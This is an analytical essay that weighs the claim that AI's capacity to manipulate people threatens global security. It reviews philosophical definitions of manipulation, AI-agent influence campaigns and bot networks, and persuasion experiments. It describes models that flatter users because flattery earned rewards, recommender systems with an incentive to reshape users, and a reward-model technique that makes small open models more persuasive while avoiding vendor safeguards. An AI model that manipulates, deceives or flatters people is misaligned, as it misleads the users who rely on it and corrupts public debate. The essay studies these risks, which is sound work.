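# Is AI's Combined Capacity to Manipulate People an Unprecedented Global Security Threat?

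## The claim and what it asserts

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can write fluent text, hold long conversations and run social media accounts, and governments, companies and private groups already use them to try to sway public opinion. Some researchers and former intelligence officers regard this as a new kind of threat to international security, while others regard it as familiar propaganda that is now cheaper to produce. Shlomit Wagman takes the first view in *Weaponized AI*, a commentary for Harvard's Ash Center. She warns that AI's potential to "manufacture consensus and manipulate societal systems" poses "an unprecedented challenge to global security and democratic institutions".

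The sentence comes near the end of her piece, just after "the stakes are existential". Before it, she lists dangers under four headings. Psychological warfare covers misinformation and deepfakes (AI-made recordings that imitate a real person), such as a faked speech by a head of state that brings two countries close to war before anyone has checked it. Election interference covers invented scandals, altered public records and false portrayals of candidates, which could change results and weaken trust in the institutions that count the votes. Fraud includes scam messages tailored to each victim, and a fake chief financial officer who told an employee on a video call to transfer $25 million. Critical infrastructure covers automated cyberattacks on power grids, satellites and military communications, as well as the help AI might give to groups that want nuclear or biological weapons.

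Much of this has little to do with swaying a population. Fraud deceives people one at a time, for money. An attack on a power grid mostly exploits software flaws and doesn't require changing anyone's opinion. The most physically destructive items on Wagman's list therefore don't support her sentence about consensus and manipulation. Only the material under her headings on psychological warfare and elections could support it. There she describes false content and its targeting, but gives no example of manufactured consensus, such as many fake accounts making a fringe view look popular.

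Wagman also cites no study of whether such content changes minds, and she doesn't compare AI with any earlier form of propaganda, although "unprecedented" implies a comparison. Her only real-life examples are of fraud. The piece is a short call for action that ends by proposing global standards, so it would be unfair to judge it as research. But *The War over Wartime Narratives*, in the Cairo Review, contains nearly the same claim, with autonomous AI agents and synthetic consensus as the danger to global security and democracy. Because several people have made the claim independently, it deserves a fuller argument than Wagman had room for.

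Her wording also leaves open what would count against the claim. "Potential" refers to what AI could do, but she also writes that AI will "continue" to pose the challenge, which implies that it already does. A finding that AI has not yet decided any election would count against the claim about the present, but only weakly against the claim about what is possible.

### Four terms

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word, or more precisely the next fragment of a word. By repeating this prediction, it can write whole texts, such as an answer to a question, a news article, or a complaint about fuel prices in the voice of a retired teacher. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots built on such models. Some developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, release models that anyone can download and run on their own machines, where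 the developer cannot see how they are used.

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools and a goal to work towards over many steps. Mako (2026), in *Why Europe’s Safeguards Against AI Disinformation Won’t Stop Russia’s Next Move*, explains that earlier tools for influence campaigns mainly produced content on command, whereas an agent receives an objective, navigates platforms, uses outside software, checks its own progress and changes course when something fails, with hardly any human involvement. For example, an agent told to make a minister look unpopular could write posts, publish them through several accounts, see which drew replies and write more like those.

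A bot network is a set of fake accounts that pose as unconnected people but are controlled by one operator. Operators often use it to fool the platform's ranking software as well as the human audience. In Fast Company's *How GenAI makes foreign influence campaigns on social media even worse*, a researcher at Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media describes operators who publish a message from one account, have their other accounts "like" and "unlike" it hundreds of times, and delete everything once the message has spread. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026), running such a network used to take a lot of labour, and its repetitiveness exposed it. The Indiana group looks for this repetition by searching for accounts that post in sync, share identical links or images, or boost the same users.

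Language models remove one of these clues, because a thousand accounts no longer need to repeat the same sentence. The Indiana group found a network of 1,140 bots that used ChatGPT to promote fake news sites and cryptocurrency scams. The bots replied to one another and to real people, and according to the researcher, software for detecting machine-written text could not tell such accounts from human ones under real conditions. Clues in how accounts behave, such as timing and shared links, may remain useful for longer because they do not depend on wording.

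An influence operation is an organised and usually covert effort to change what a population believes or does. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) uses a somewhat narrower definition, which requires the people behind the effort to conceal who they are or what they intend. An influence operation does not have to use bots. Jessica Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, describes a Russia-linked group that used ChatGPT to build a credible-looking research institute, with papers, an index and a list of real experts who had never agreed to appear on it, though few people saw its posts. Conversely, a bot network that promotes cryptocurrency scams is not an influence operation, because its owner wants money and does not care what anyone believes afterwards.

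One set of cases from 2026 combines all four terms. A report in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, *هل تحوّل الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى سلاح في حرب النفوذ؟* ("Has AI become a weapon in the war for influence?"), relays a New York Times account, based on US officials and researchers, of campaigns by Iran, China and Israeli groups. They combined freely available language models, mostly Chinese, with agents. Hundreds of agents set up fake accounts on X, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, then published political material and replied to users with limited human involvement. One Israeli company, IntelEye, described its part as a test of how people might misuse such models. A co-founder acknowledged buying 10,000 accounts, of which about 1,000 were active, and said the accounts had only modest success in drawing users into conversation.

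### Five premises

Wagman's sentence packs together several assertions, and each needs a different kind of evidence. Written out, they are:

1. AI persuades at least as well as skilled people do, and at low cost.
2. Many AI systems together can shape what people take others to believe, and what their sources of information tell them.
3. This influence changes beliefs or conduct outside the laboratory.
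4. It differs enough from earlier propaganda to deserve the word "unprecedented".
5. The harm it could do is grave and wide enough to be a matter of global security in its own right.

The best evidence for the alarmed view comes from experiments that test persuasive skill directly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, comparing AI systems with professional canvassers, world championship debaters and others. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive. But the participants were willing, and the experiments tested persuasion, in which a person receives reasons and can reject them. Wagman's claim is about manipulation, which works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Skill at persuasion may or may not carry over to manipulation.

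The premise about combined capacity concerns the influence that AI systems have jointly, including effects that no single system has alone. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) deals mainly with this premise. It describes an AI swarm as a set of AI-run accounts with lasting identities that pursue a shared goal and adapt to responses with little supervision. Such a swarm could produce synthetic consensus, the false impression that many independent people agree. The effect comes from the number of accounts and from their seeming to be unconnected, so no single account has to be eloquent. The premise also covers the sources that people consult. In *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation*, Anthony Vinci, a former CIA officer, points to a Russia-backed network that fills hundreds of websites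 with stories to get chatbots to repeat them.

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that AI systems persuade people in experiments, but he questions whether this carries over to the outside world. In his view, being persuasive is easy compared with getting someone's attention in the first place.

Renée DiResta, a propaganda researcher at Georgetown University, said in an interview in taz's *Falschinformationen vor US-Zwischenwahl*, a German newspaper article from the week of the 2026 US midterm elections, that AI had changed the economics of spreading false stories but had not fundamentally altered the interplay of influencers, algorithms and crowds that spreads them. Fakes have become cheap to make and far more numerous, and checking them takes more and more effort. Vinci sees a larger break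 because AI can tailor its content to one person's stated beliefs and respond in real time, work that once took well-paid teams weeks. Both describe a fall in cost, but they differ over whether a fall that steep amounts to a new kind of thing. The answer depends on how "unprecedented" is defined.

Wagman's strongest example of grave harm is the faked speech that brings two states to the edge of war. Schroeder and colleagues are more restrained. They present the harms as conditional on how platforms, advertising markets and moderation work, and they describe them as harms to democracy. Calling the same harms a matter of global security "in its own right" adds the claim that AI manipulation can itself cause severe harm, and not only aggravate wars, coups or epidemics that have other causes.

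### How the premises come apart

None of these five statements follows from the others, and published positions combine them in quite different ways.

A common view is that AI persuades well but has little effect in the world. Linch (2026) considers this probably true in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought. Tadepalli (2026) takes a firmer position in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calling the systems superhuman on paper but finding no evidence of their persuasion in real-world use. The two claims are compatible because researchers pay participants to talk to the chatbot, while a voter scrolling through a feed has no such reason to stay. A campaign may therefore have an excellent persuader that hardly anyone talks to. The lack of evidence is a weaker reason to conclude that AI persuasion has no effect, though, because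 covert campaigns are hard to observe and small effects on opinion are hard to measure in a noisy election.

Conversely, AI that argued no better than an average person could still do grave harm if it created information chaos, a state in which so much fake material circulates that people can dismiss real footage of a war crime as fake. The Cipher Brief's *The Last Undefended Perimeter* reports on more than a thousand AI-generated videos that the company Sensity AI attributes to a Russian production system, with separate lines for Ukrainian soldiers, Ukrainian civilians and Western audiences. On this account, the makers aim to create such chaos rather than to convince anyone of a particular proposition. The videos show what their makers produced and whom they meant to reach, but counting them cannot show whether soldiers or voters became less able to tell what was true.

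The claim could survive without the premise about persuasive skill, because synthetic consensus and information chaos could lead to the same harm. But it needs all four of the other premises if it is about manipulation that is already under way. A conjunction can be no more probable than its least probable part, and it is usually much less probable. If a reader gives each of the four premises a probability of 80 percent and treats them as independent, the probability that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. The true figure could be higher, because the premises are likely to be related (proof that an AI campaign had swung a national election would raise most people's estimate of the possible harm). Still, someone who finds every premise plausible may rationally doubt the conclusion.

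Whether an operation is new is also a separate question from whether it is effective. IntelEye's agent-run accounts were new, but according to the co-founder they achieved little. An operation could also be very effective using old methods, with AI used only to reduce labor costs.

Finally, a reader can accept that AI's combined capacity to manipulate people is unprecedented and still deny that it is a global security threat. Even if AI swarms do shift votes by means no earlier propagandist had, a government might reasonably treat this as a matter for electoral law and platform regulation, as it treats mass online fraud as a matter for the police, without ranking it with war and pandemics. To persuade such a reader, a defender of the claim has to show how manipulated opinion could lead to harm on that scale. Wagman's scenario of a faked speech by a head of state shows one way this could happen,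 but it requires only one convincing recording and a few frightened officials who act before checking. Because it doesn't require manufactured consensus or many AI systems working on a population, it supports a different and narrower claim than the one in her conclusion.

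## Manipulation and persuasion

How far experiments on persuasion support Wagman's claim depends on exactly how persuasion differs from manipulation.

A doctor persuades a patient when she shows him the trial results for a drug and answers his questions about side effects, because he can evaluate the information and reject it. She would be manipulating him if she deceived him with an invented trial result, or if she bypassed his judgement by waiting until he was too frightened to think before asking for his signature. Manipulation also implies success, so an operator who posts ten thousand lies that nobody believes has only tried to manipulate people.

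Coercion removes every acceptable option but one, usually with a threat. It doesn't impair the victim's judgement, and someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint has reasoned well. Deception means causing someone to believe what the deceiver thinks is false. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats deception as one kind of manipulation, since a manipulator can also influence someone without creating false beliefs, for instance by exploiting their guilt.

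Some writers on AI use these words differently. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" for both honest argument and manipulation. A finding about AI "persuasion" may therefore concern honest argument, manipulation or a mixture.

### Three philosophical accounts

Philosophers have tried since at least the 1970s to say what all manipulation has in common. Defining it as influence that bypasses reason is too narrow, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, with a major revision in 2026) points out. That definition would cover subliminal advertising if it worked as people imagine, with a message too brief to notice making someone buy a drink. But it leaves out someone who exaggerates the benefits of a plan. His target thinks about what he tells her, yet most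 people would call him manipulative. Defining manipulation as any non-rational influence is too broad. A graphic picture of the damage smoking does may tell smokers nothing new and work entirely on their feelings, but neither it nor dressing up for a job interview is obviously manipulative.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This is appealing because a person who knows that someone is trying to sway her can take this into account and resist. The usual counterexample is nagging. A parent whose teenager pesters her for a new phone knows what the teenager is doing, and the targets of most guilt trips are similarly aware. Radim Belohrad has suggested that it is the manipulator's intention that must be hidden, but the teenager's intention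 is obvious too. Carroll and colleagues defend a version of the hidden-influence view by classifying influence that people know about as persuasion if they assent to it and coercion if they don't. This is consistent, but it implies that a child who nags a reluctant parent is coercing them.

Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that to manipulate someone is to try to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. For example, beliefs ought to be true, attention ought to go to what matters for the choice, and emotions ought to fit the situation. This account explains why guilt trips are manipulative, because the guilt is excessive whether or not the target sees what is happening. It has more trouble with emotional blackmail. If a friend says he will end the friendship unless she cancels her trip, she may correctly believe him, feel an appropriate amount of distress, and give in.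 Noggle replied in 2025 that such pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a kind of mistake. That fits some cases, but a person might reasonably decide that the friendship is worth more than the trip.

Philosophers also disagree about who sets the ideals. In Noggle's 1996 version, the manipulator tries to induce a state that he regards as faulty, while Jason Hanna requires the state to actually be faulty. The difference matters for propaganda because people who believe it spread much of it. A volunteer who sincerely passes on a false story about a candidate isn't a manipulator on Noggle's version, though he may be on Hanna's. The operator who invented the story and fed it to him is a manipulator on both.

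None of these accounts covers every case, and some philosophers, such as Shlomo Cohen, have concluded that no strict definition can. This matters less for influence operations, because the counterexamples mostly involve open pressure between people who know each other, such as nagging, sulking and threats to end a friendship. Influence operations rely mainly on false identities and false or slanted claims, which are manipulative on both the hidden-influence account and Noggle's.

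Wagman also writes of manipulating "societal systems", which differs from manipulating people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Joel Rudinow's story of a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer. The officer believes him. The psychiatrist doesn't, but the hospital's rules require her to admit anyone the police bring in as suicidal. The man has deceived the officer and gamed the system that binds the psychiatrist. Bot operators who game a platform's ranking software to promote a post do much the same thing. They manipulate people only if users then see the post near the top of their feeds and take its position as a sign of real interest.

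### How AI researchers have adapted these accounts

Carroll and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems that manipulate people even though no designer intended it. They describe manipulation along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so would raise its reward in training. To find such incentives, the researchers diagram what affects what and look for a path from the system's actions, through some feature of the user, to the reward. For example, a program that recommends posts might earn a reward for every click. The posts it shows today affect the user's mood and tastes, which affect what the user clicks on next month. If training rewards total clicks over a long period, the program has an incentive to turn the user into someone who clicks more, but it may lack the data or ability to act on that incentive.

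Carroll and colleagues define a system as intending a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition does not require consciousness. It distinguishes systematic behaviour from accidents, but there is no agreed way to detect such planning inside a language model. Carroll and colleagues also consider covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them, a likely precondition of manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies their scheme to European law, accepts covertness as a good proxy but warns that relying on it can backfire.

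Harm is the hardest of the four to measure, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If a user's politics moved to the right over a year of using a recommender system, someone has to estimate what their politics would have been without it, and then judge whether the difference was bad. People with different politics will disagree about whether it was.

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google, define manipulation by a system's output. Both rational persuasion and manipulation are likely to change or reinforce what users think or do. Rational persuasion does this with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the user's decision-making. A researcher can apply this definition to a transcript without knowing what went on inside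 the model. But they admit that the two are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach, for example, may cite good evidence for exercise and shame a client about his body in the same conversation.

They also distinguish harm done by the process of influence from harm done by its outcome. An AI system could use only good arguments to persuade someone to eat a healthier diet, and that person could still develop an eating disorder. Manipulation damages a person's autonomy even if the decision turns out well. Calling something manipulation therefore doesn't establish that it is dangerous on a large scale.

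### Manipulation without intentions

Most philosophical accounts describe a manipulator who wants something, and it is unclear whether a language model wants anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries different content and notifications and keeps whatever gets more people to buy a product or vote for a candidate. It might end up using tricks that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

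People can manipulate others without much of a plan, so the algorithm's lack of intention may not be a reason to find another word for what it does. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get his way and be reckless about the means, and small children manipulate before they can form complicated intentions. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* builds on this idea and defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator doesn't care whether his method shows people real reasons, only whether it works. Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference", because manipulators often plan with great care. The algorithm easily fits this definition, since it selects its methods purely by their effect.

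In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that what matters for ethics and safety is how AI systems affect people, not whether they really have beliefs. If manipulation likewise depends on how an influence works on its target, a system without intentions can manipulate. Intention still affects who is to blame and what is likely to happen next, because an adversary with a goal will look for another route when a platform blocks the first one. A human usually supplies the intention in an influence operation, so the question of whether AI needs intentions to manipulate arises mostly when nobody ordered the influence.

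### Four hard cases

Suppose a chatbot is asked about the safety of nuclear power and gives only true facts, describing every major accident but leaving out the decades in which most plants ran without one. Carroll and colleagues give a smaller example, in which someone tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about real recent crashes. The user can check each fact but can't see what the chatbot has omitted. This is persuasion when the chatbot is openly an advocate, like a barrister or a party canvasser, because users expect a one-sided case. A chatbot that presents itself as a neutral adviser is manipulating users, because it hides the selection and leads them to pay too much attention to accidents. El-Sayed and colleagues place such cherry-picking in the middle of their ranking of risks, below outright deception.

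A harder case is a chatbot that gives accurate and balanced advice about boilers while a gas company secretly pays for it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective hidden from them, and this chatbot seems to qualify. It qualifies less clearly on Noggle's account, because everything the user now believes about boilers may be true. But the speaker's identity is also evidence, and people sensibly discount advice from someone who profits from it. A rough test is whether the user would have given the advice less weight if they had known about the sponsor. If so, the concealment made the advice more persuasive, and to that extent the chatbot manipulated the user. The test can overstate the manipulation, since some people will dismiss a sound argument if they learn that a company they dislike paid for it.

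A thousand fake accounts could each post something true, such as the official figure for the rise in fuel prices. Together, the posts would give the false impression that a thousand separate people were worried enough to write about it. Readers would reasonably treat that as information about public opinion, and it might also make them reluctant to disagree. El-Sayed and colleagues list misrepresented identity and pressure to conform among the mechanisms with the highest risk of harm. This is manipulation on both the hidden-influence account and Noggle's, but a fact-checker who checked the posts one by one would find nothing false. Definitions that apply only to single messages or conversations exclude this kind of case, which matters most for the claim about AI's combined capacity.

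The last case is an assistant that flatters its user because flattery earned rewards in training. Developers commonly ask people to rate a model's answers, build a second program that predicts the ratings, and then train the model to score highly. If raters like praise, the model learns to give it. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which larger models were more likely to agree with users, even about wrong answers in arithmetic. A user told that his poor business plan is brilliant ends up with a false belief and misplaced confidence, so his state of mind falls short of Noggle's ideals. But Noggle's definition also requires an attempt, and the model may flatter out of something like habit, without any planning. The praise is most clearly manipulation under Klenk's definition, because training selected it for winning approval, regardless of whether the user had earned it.

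Even so, flattery of this kind is weak support for Wagman. It affirms the views of socialists and nationalists alike, so it doesn't move a population towards any view an adversary has chosen. It could still make people more stubborn, or more willing to trust the assistant when it does take a side.

### What experiments on persuasion can show

In most experiments on AI influence, people give their opinion, talk to an AI system or read something it wrote, and then give their opinion again. Results like those of Hackenburg and colleagues support a claim about manipulation only if we also assume that a system good at changing minds with reasons is also good at changing them by deception or by bypassing people's judgement.

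Measuring a shift in opinion doesn't by itself show whether participants changed their minds because of a sound argument or an invented statistic they never checked. Some of the effect in a persuasion experiment may therefore be due to manipulation. Finding out how much would require checking the transcripts for false claims, flattery and other manipulative tactics.

People who are worried about AI can fairly reply that the same skill serves deception. Anticipating objections, finding the point that matters to a particular listener and staying patient for an hour are as useful to a liar as to an honest advocate. A liar can also make up the perfect fact when no real one exists. El-Sayed and colleagues see little harm in tailoring honest arguments to a person's interests, but note that the same ability lets a system aim scare stories at people prone to anxiety.

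Skill at persuading people of true things may not fully carry over to persuading them of false ones. If AI systems persuade largely because they can produce many accurate and relevant facts, they lose part of that advantage when they argue for something false. Listeners can also discover a lie by looking it up, and may then trust the speaker less. General arguments about skill can't establish how often this happens, so it has to be measured.

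The most direct evidence would come from an experiment that randomly assigns people to an honest version of a model, a version that is free to deceive, or a control conversation about something else. Suppose, with invented figures, that the honest version moves average opinion by 6 percentage points relative to the control group. If the deceptive version moves it by at least 6 points, the model's skill at honest persuasion carries over to deception. If the shift is only 2 points, much of that skill depended on the claims being true. Another group could talk to a model with a secret sponsor after being told about the sponsor, which would show how much of the effect depends on concealment. To support the premise that AI does at least as well as skilled people, the experiment would also need skilled human deceivers working under the same conditions. The researchers should ask everyone again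 some weeks later, after participants have had time to come across the truth.

Some existing work comes closer to manipulation than a debate does. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* builds on a study by Shen and colleagues, in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs in the short term during everyday conversations about advice. This is evidence that covert steering can work, but a change in belief doesn't by itself show whether the hidden incentive had any effect beyond that of open advice. El-Sayed and colleagues describe an OpenAI test called "Make Me Say", in which one AI system tries to get another to say a secret word without arousing suspicion. The test measures covert influence quite directly, but the target is a program playing a human.

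Ethics limits how far such research can go, because the manipulation must not do participants lasting harm. They also must not expect it, or they will be on their guard. El-Sayed and colleagues were developing tests in which a model tries to talk paid participants into something harmless, such as downloading a fake virus. A high success rate would be worrying, but people may give up a trivial precaution much more easily than a political conviction.

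## How persuasive a single AI conversation is

Premise 1 is that AI persuades at least as well as skilled people do, and at low cost. Nearly all the evidence for it comes from one type of experiment.

### The standard experiment

A participant reads a statement, such as "The government should build more nuclear power stations", and rates their agreement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to a treatment group or a control group. The treatment group has a text conversation with a language model instructed to argue for the statement. The control group usually chats with a model about something unrelated to politics. Everyone then rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' average final ratings, so if the treatment group ends at 61 and the control group at 51, the effect is 10 percentage points (pp).

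Researchers need the control group because people also change their answers for reasons other than persuasion. They may read the statement more carefully the second time, or drift towards the middle of the scale. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so these changes should be about equal in both. The remaining difference is due to the persuasive conversation.

An effect of 10 points is an average shift in agreement, so it doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 still disagrees with the statement, while someone who moves from 45 to 55 goes from disagreeing to agreeing, but both moves count equally in the average.

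### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, is the largest of these studies. UK adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The researchers count 76,977 participants across three experiments, while Simon counts more than 42,000 people, presumably because many took part more than once. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points.

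In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. In the version that *Science* accepted, a message written by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 3.6 points more. With the older GPT-4o, the message moved opinion by 6.1 points and the conversation added 2.9. The message alone therefore produced about two thirds of a conversation's effect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one in the United States. Hackenburg and colleagues had the larger sample, so their result probably deserves more weight, but the benefit of conversation may depend on the topic and on how the model uses its turns.

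Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text, could matter more. OpenAI's August 2024 and March 2025 releases of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, but the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison.

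The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. Fine-tuning models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations produced no significant gain. They had more success with a reward model, a second model trained on past conversations to predict how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of the open models they tested. Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, rose from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group that wants a persuasive model therefore doesn't need a leading company's system and can avoid its safeguards.

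The instructions given to a model also affected how persuasive it was. The most effective of eight strategies, giving people a lot of facts and evidence, had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions about personal experience. Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of such claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasion between all the experimental conditions.

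Personalisation added very little. The researchers told some models how participants had first rated the issue and why, and trained others on data that included age, gender and party. On average this added 0.4 points, and no version added more than 1. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had already found no significant difference in persuasiveness between tailored and untailored messages by GPT-4. These results weaken Vinci's argument that AI is a larger break with the past because it can tailor content to one person's beliefs. But any chatbot adapts to what the user has just written, so the experiments mainly show that giving it extra information about the user adds little. They also did not test the use of personal data to choose whom to approach.

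### Accuracy falls as persuasion rises

Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81 percent as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in the average condition.

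There is little evidence that the falsehoods were what persuaded people. In one condition, the researchers told a large model to make up information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model without that instruction. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Science News that lies are not more compelling than the truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The test was weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

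False claims would be useful to a propagandist even if they were only as persuasive as true ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the paper on expert persuaders mentioned earlier, found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Participants also seemed unable to tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how much participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. A persuader therefore seems able to make a fair number of false statements and still be persuasive, at least during a conversation in which people have little reason to look anything up. This has not been tested with persuaders whose claims are mostly false. Rand also warns, in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters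 in either direction* (2026), that accurate claims can mislead by omission, as with the chatbot that described only nuclear accidents.

### Candidates in real elections

People may have thought little about many of the issues in these experiments, so persuading them about candidates in a national election is a harder test. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments conducted during the 2024 US presidential, 2025 Canadian federal and 2025 Polish presidential campaigns. Participants were randomly assigned to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates.

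The conversations shifted preferences in all three countries, and by more than video adverts usually do, but the shifts in the US were still small. In the published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one *Nature* referee put the US shifts at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale and doubted that this would matter in an election with so many competing messages. Another referee pointed out that a supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has barely changed their view, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint.

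The reviews also report that the model arguing for Donald Trump made more false statements than the one arguing for Kamala Harris. This happened even though the models had explicit instructions to be truthful, according to a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025).

### AI against skilled people

The experiments described so far show that AI can persuade, but premise 1 also depends on how AI compares with skilled people. The best available comparison is the expert study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Participants discussed one of ten UK policy issues by text and weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The human persuaders had strong incentives, and all but the ordinary survey workers could win a top prize of £1,000. The debaters also chose the issues, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation.

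| Human persuaders | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 survey workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers found no individual human who reliably beat the AI systems. The best individual estimate, for one of the coached debaters, was 9.9 points, about 4 points below the AI average. Among participants who had opposed the statement, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group. These percentages better indicate how many people changed sides than an average does.

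The coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that let the debaters practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims. Their average effect rose by 1 point, which could easily be chance.

Limiting the AI was far more effective. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to do it, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. (The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1.7 to 1.6, so a small difference in either direction remains possible.)

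The tie shows that the advantage depends on how much the AI can write in the time, rather than on better word choice or a deeper understanding of the listener. The limited AI systems made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants also rated them lower, most of all on the strength of their arguments and on how much people felt they had learned. But the experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects.

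The number of claims also can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies that coached debaters made between four and five. The limited AI made more than twice as many but only tied with them. Perhaps the debaters chose their points better, or perhaps a claim in a 50-word message persuades less than one with room for an explanation.

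Even the tie is impressive, because the AI systems matched some of the world's best debaters at the debaters' own pace, and an operator can run far more copies of a model than it could hire champion debaters. However, the result suggests that AI would lose most of its advantage when posting short replies from a fake account under a news story. The advantage should matter most in long private conversations, where the AI can write at length.

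People outside the laboratory can also write faster than these participants could. The platform disabled copying and pasting, and the human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues needed these rules to keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations, but they acknowledge that the rules may have slowed people down. A campaign worker who can paste in prepared answers might do better.

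In the last of the four experiments, the AI systems competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. The donations were real money, but the amounts were very small, and the canvassers were probably more used to asking in person than by text.

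Such conversations are very cheap to run, but Simon notes that the price of reaching people makes AI's cost advantage over ordinary campaigning much smaller.

### How long the effect lasts

Much of the effect disappears within weeks. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained a month after people talked to GPT-4o. In the US election experiment, about a third remained after more than a month.

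The longest follow-up is from September 2026, when 2,782 participants in the expert study rated the issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, the researchers gave people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and could no longer detect any effect on donations.

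In these results, AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders, but its lasting effect was small. If a campaign talked to voters the previous winter, about 2 points of the effect would remain by election day. The campaign would do better to hold its conversations in the final week or to talk to the same people repeatedly, though nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations build on each other or whether people get tired of them.

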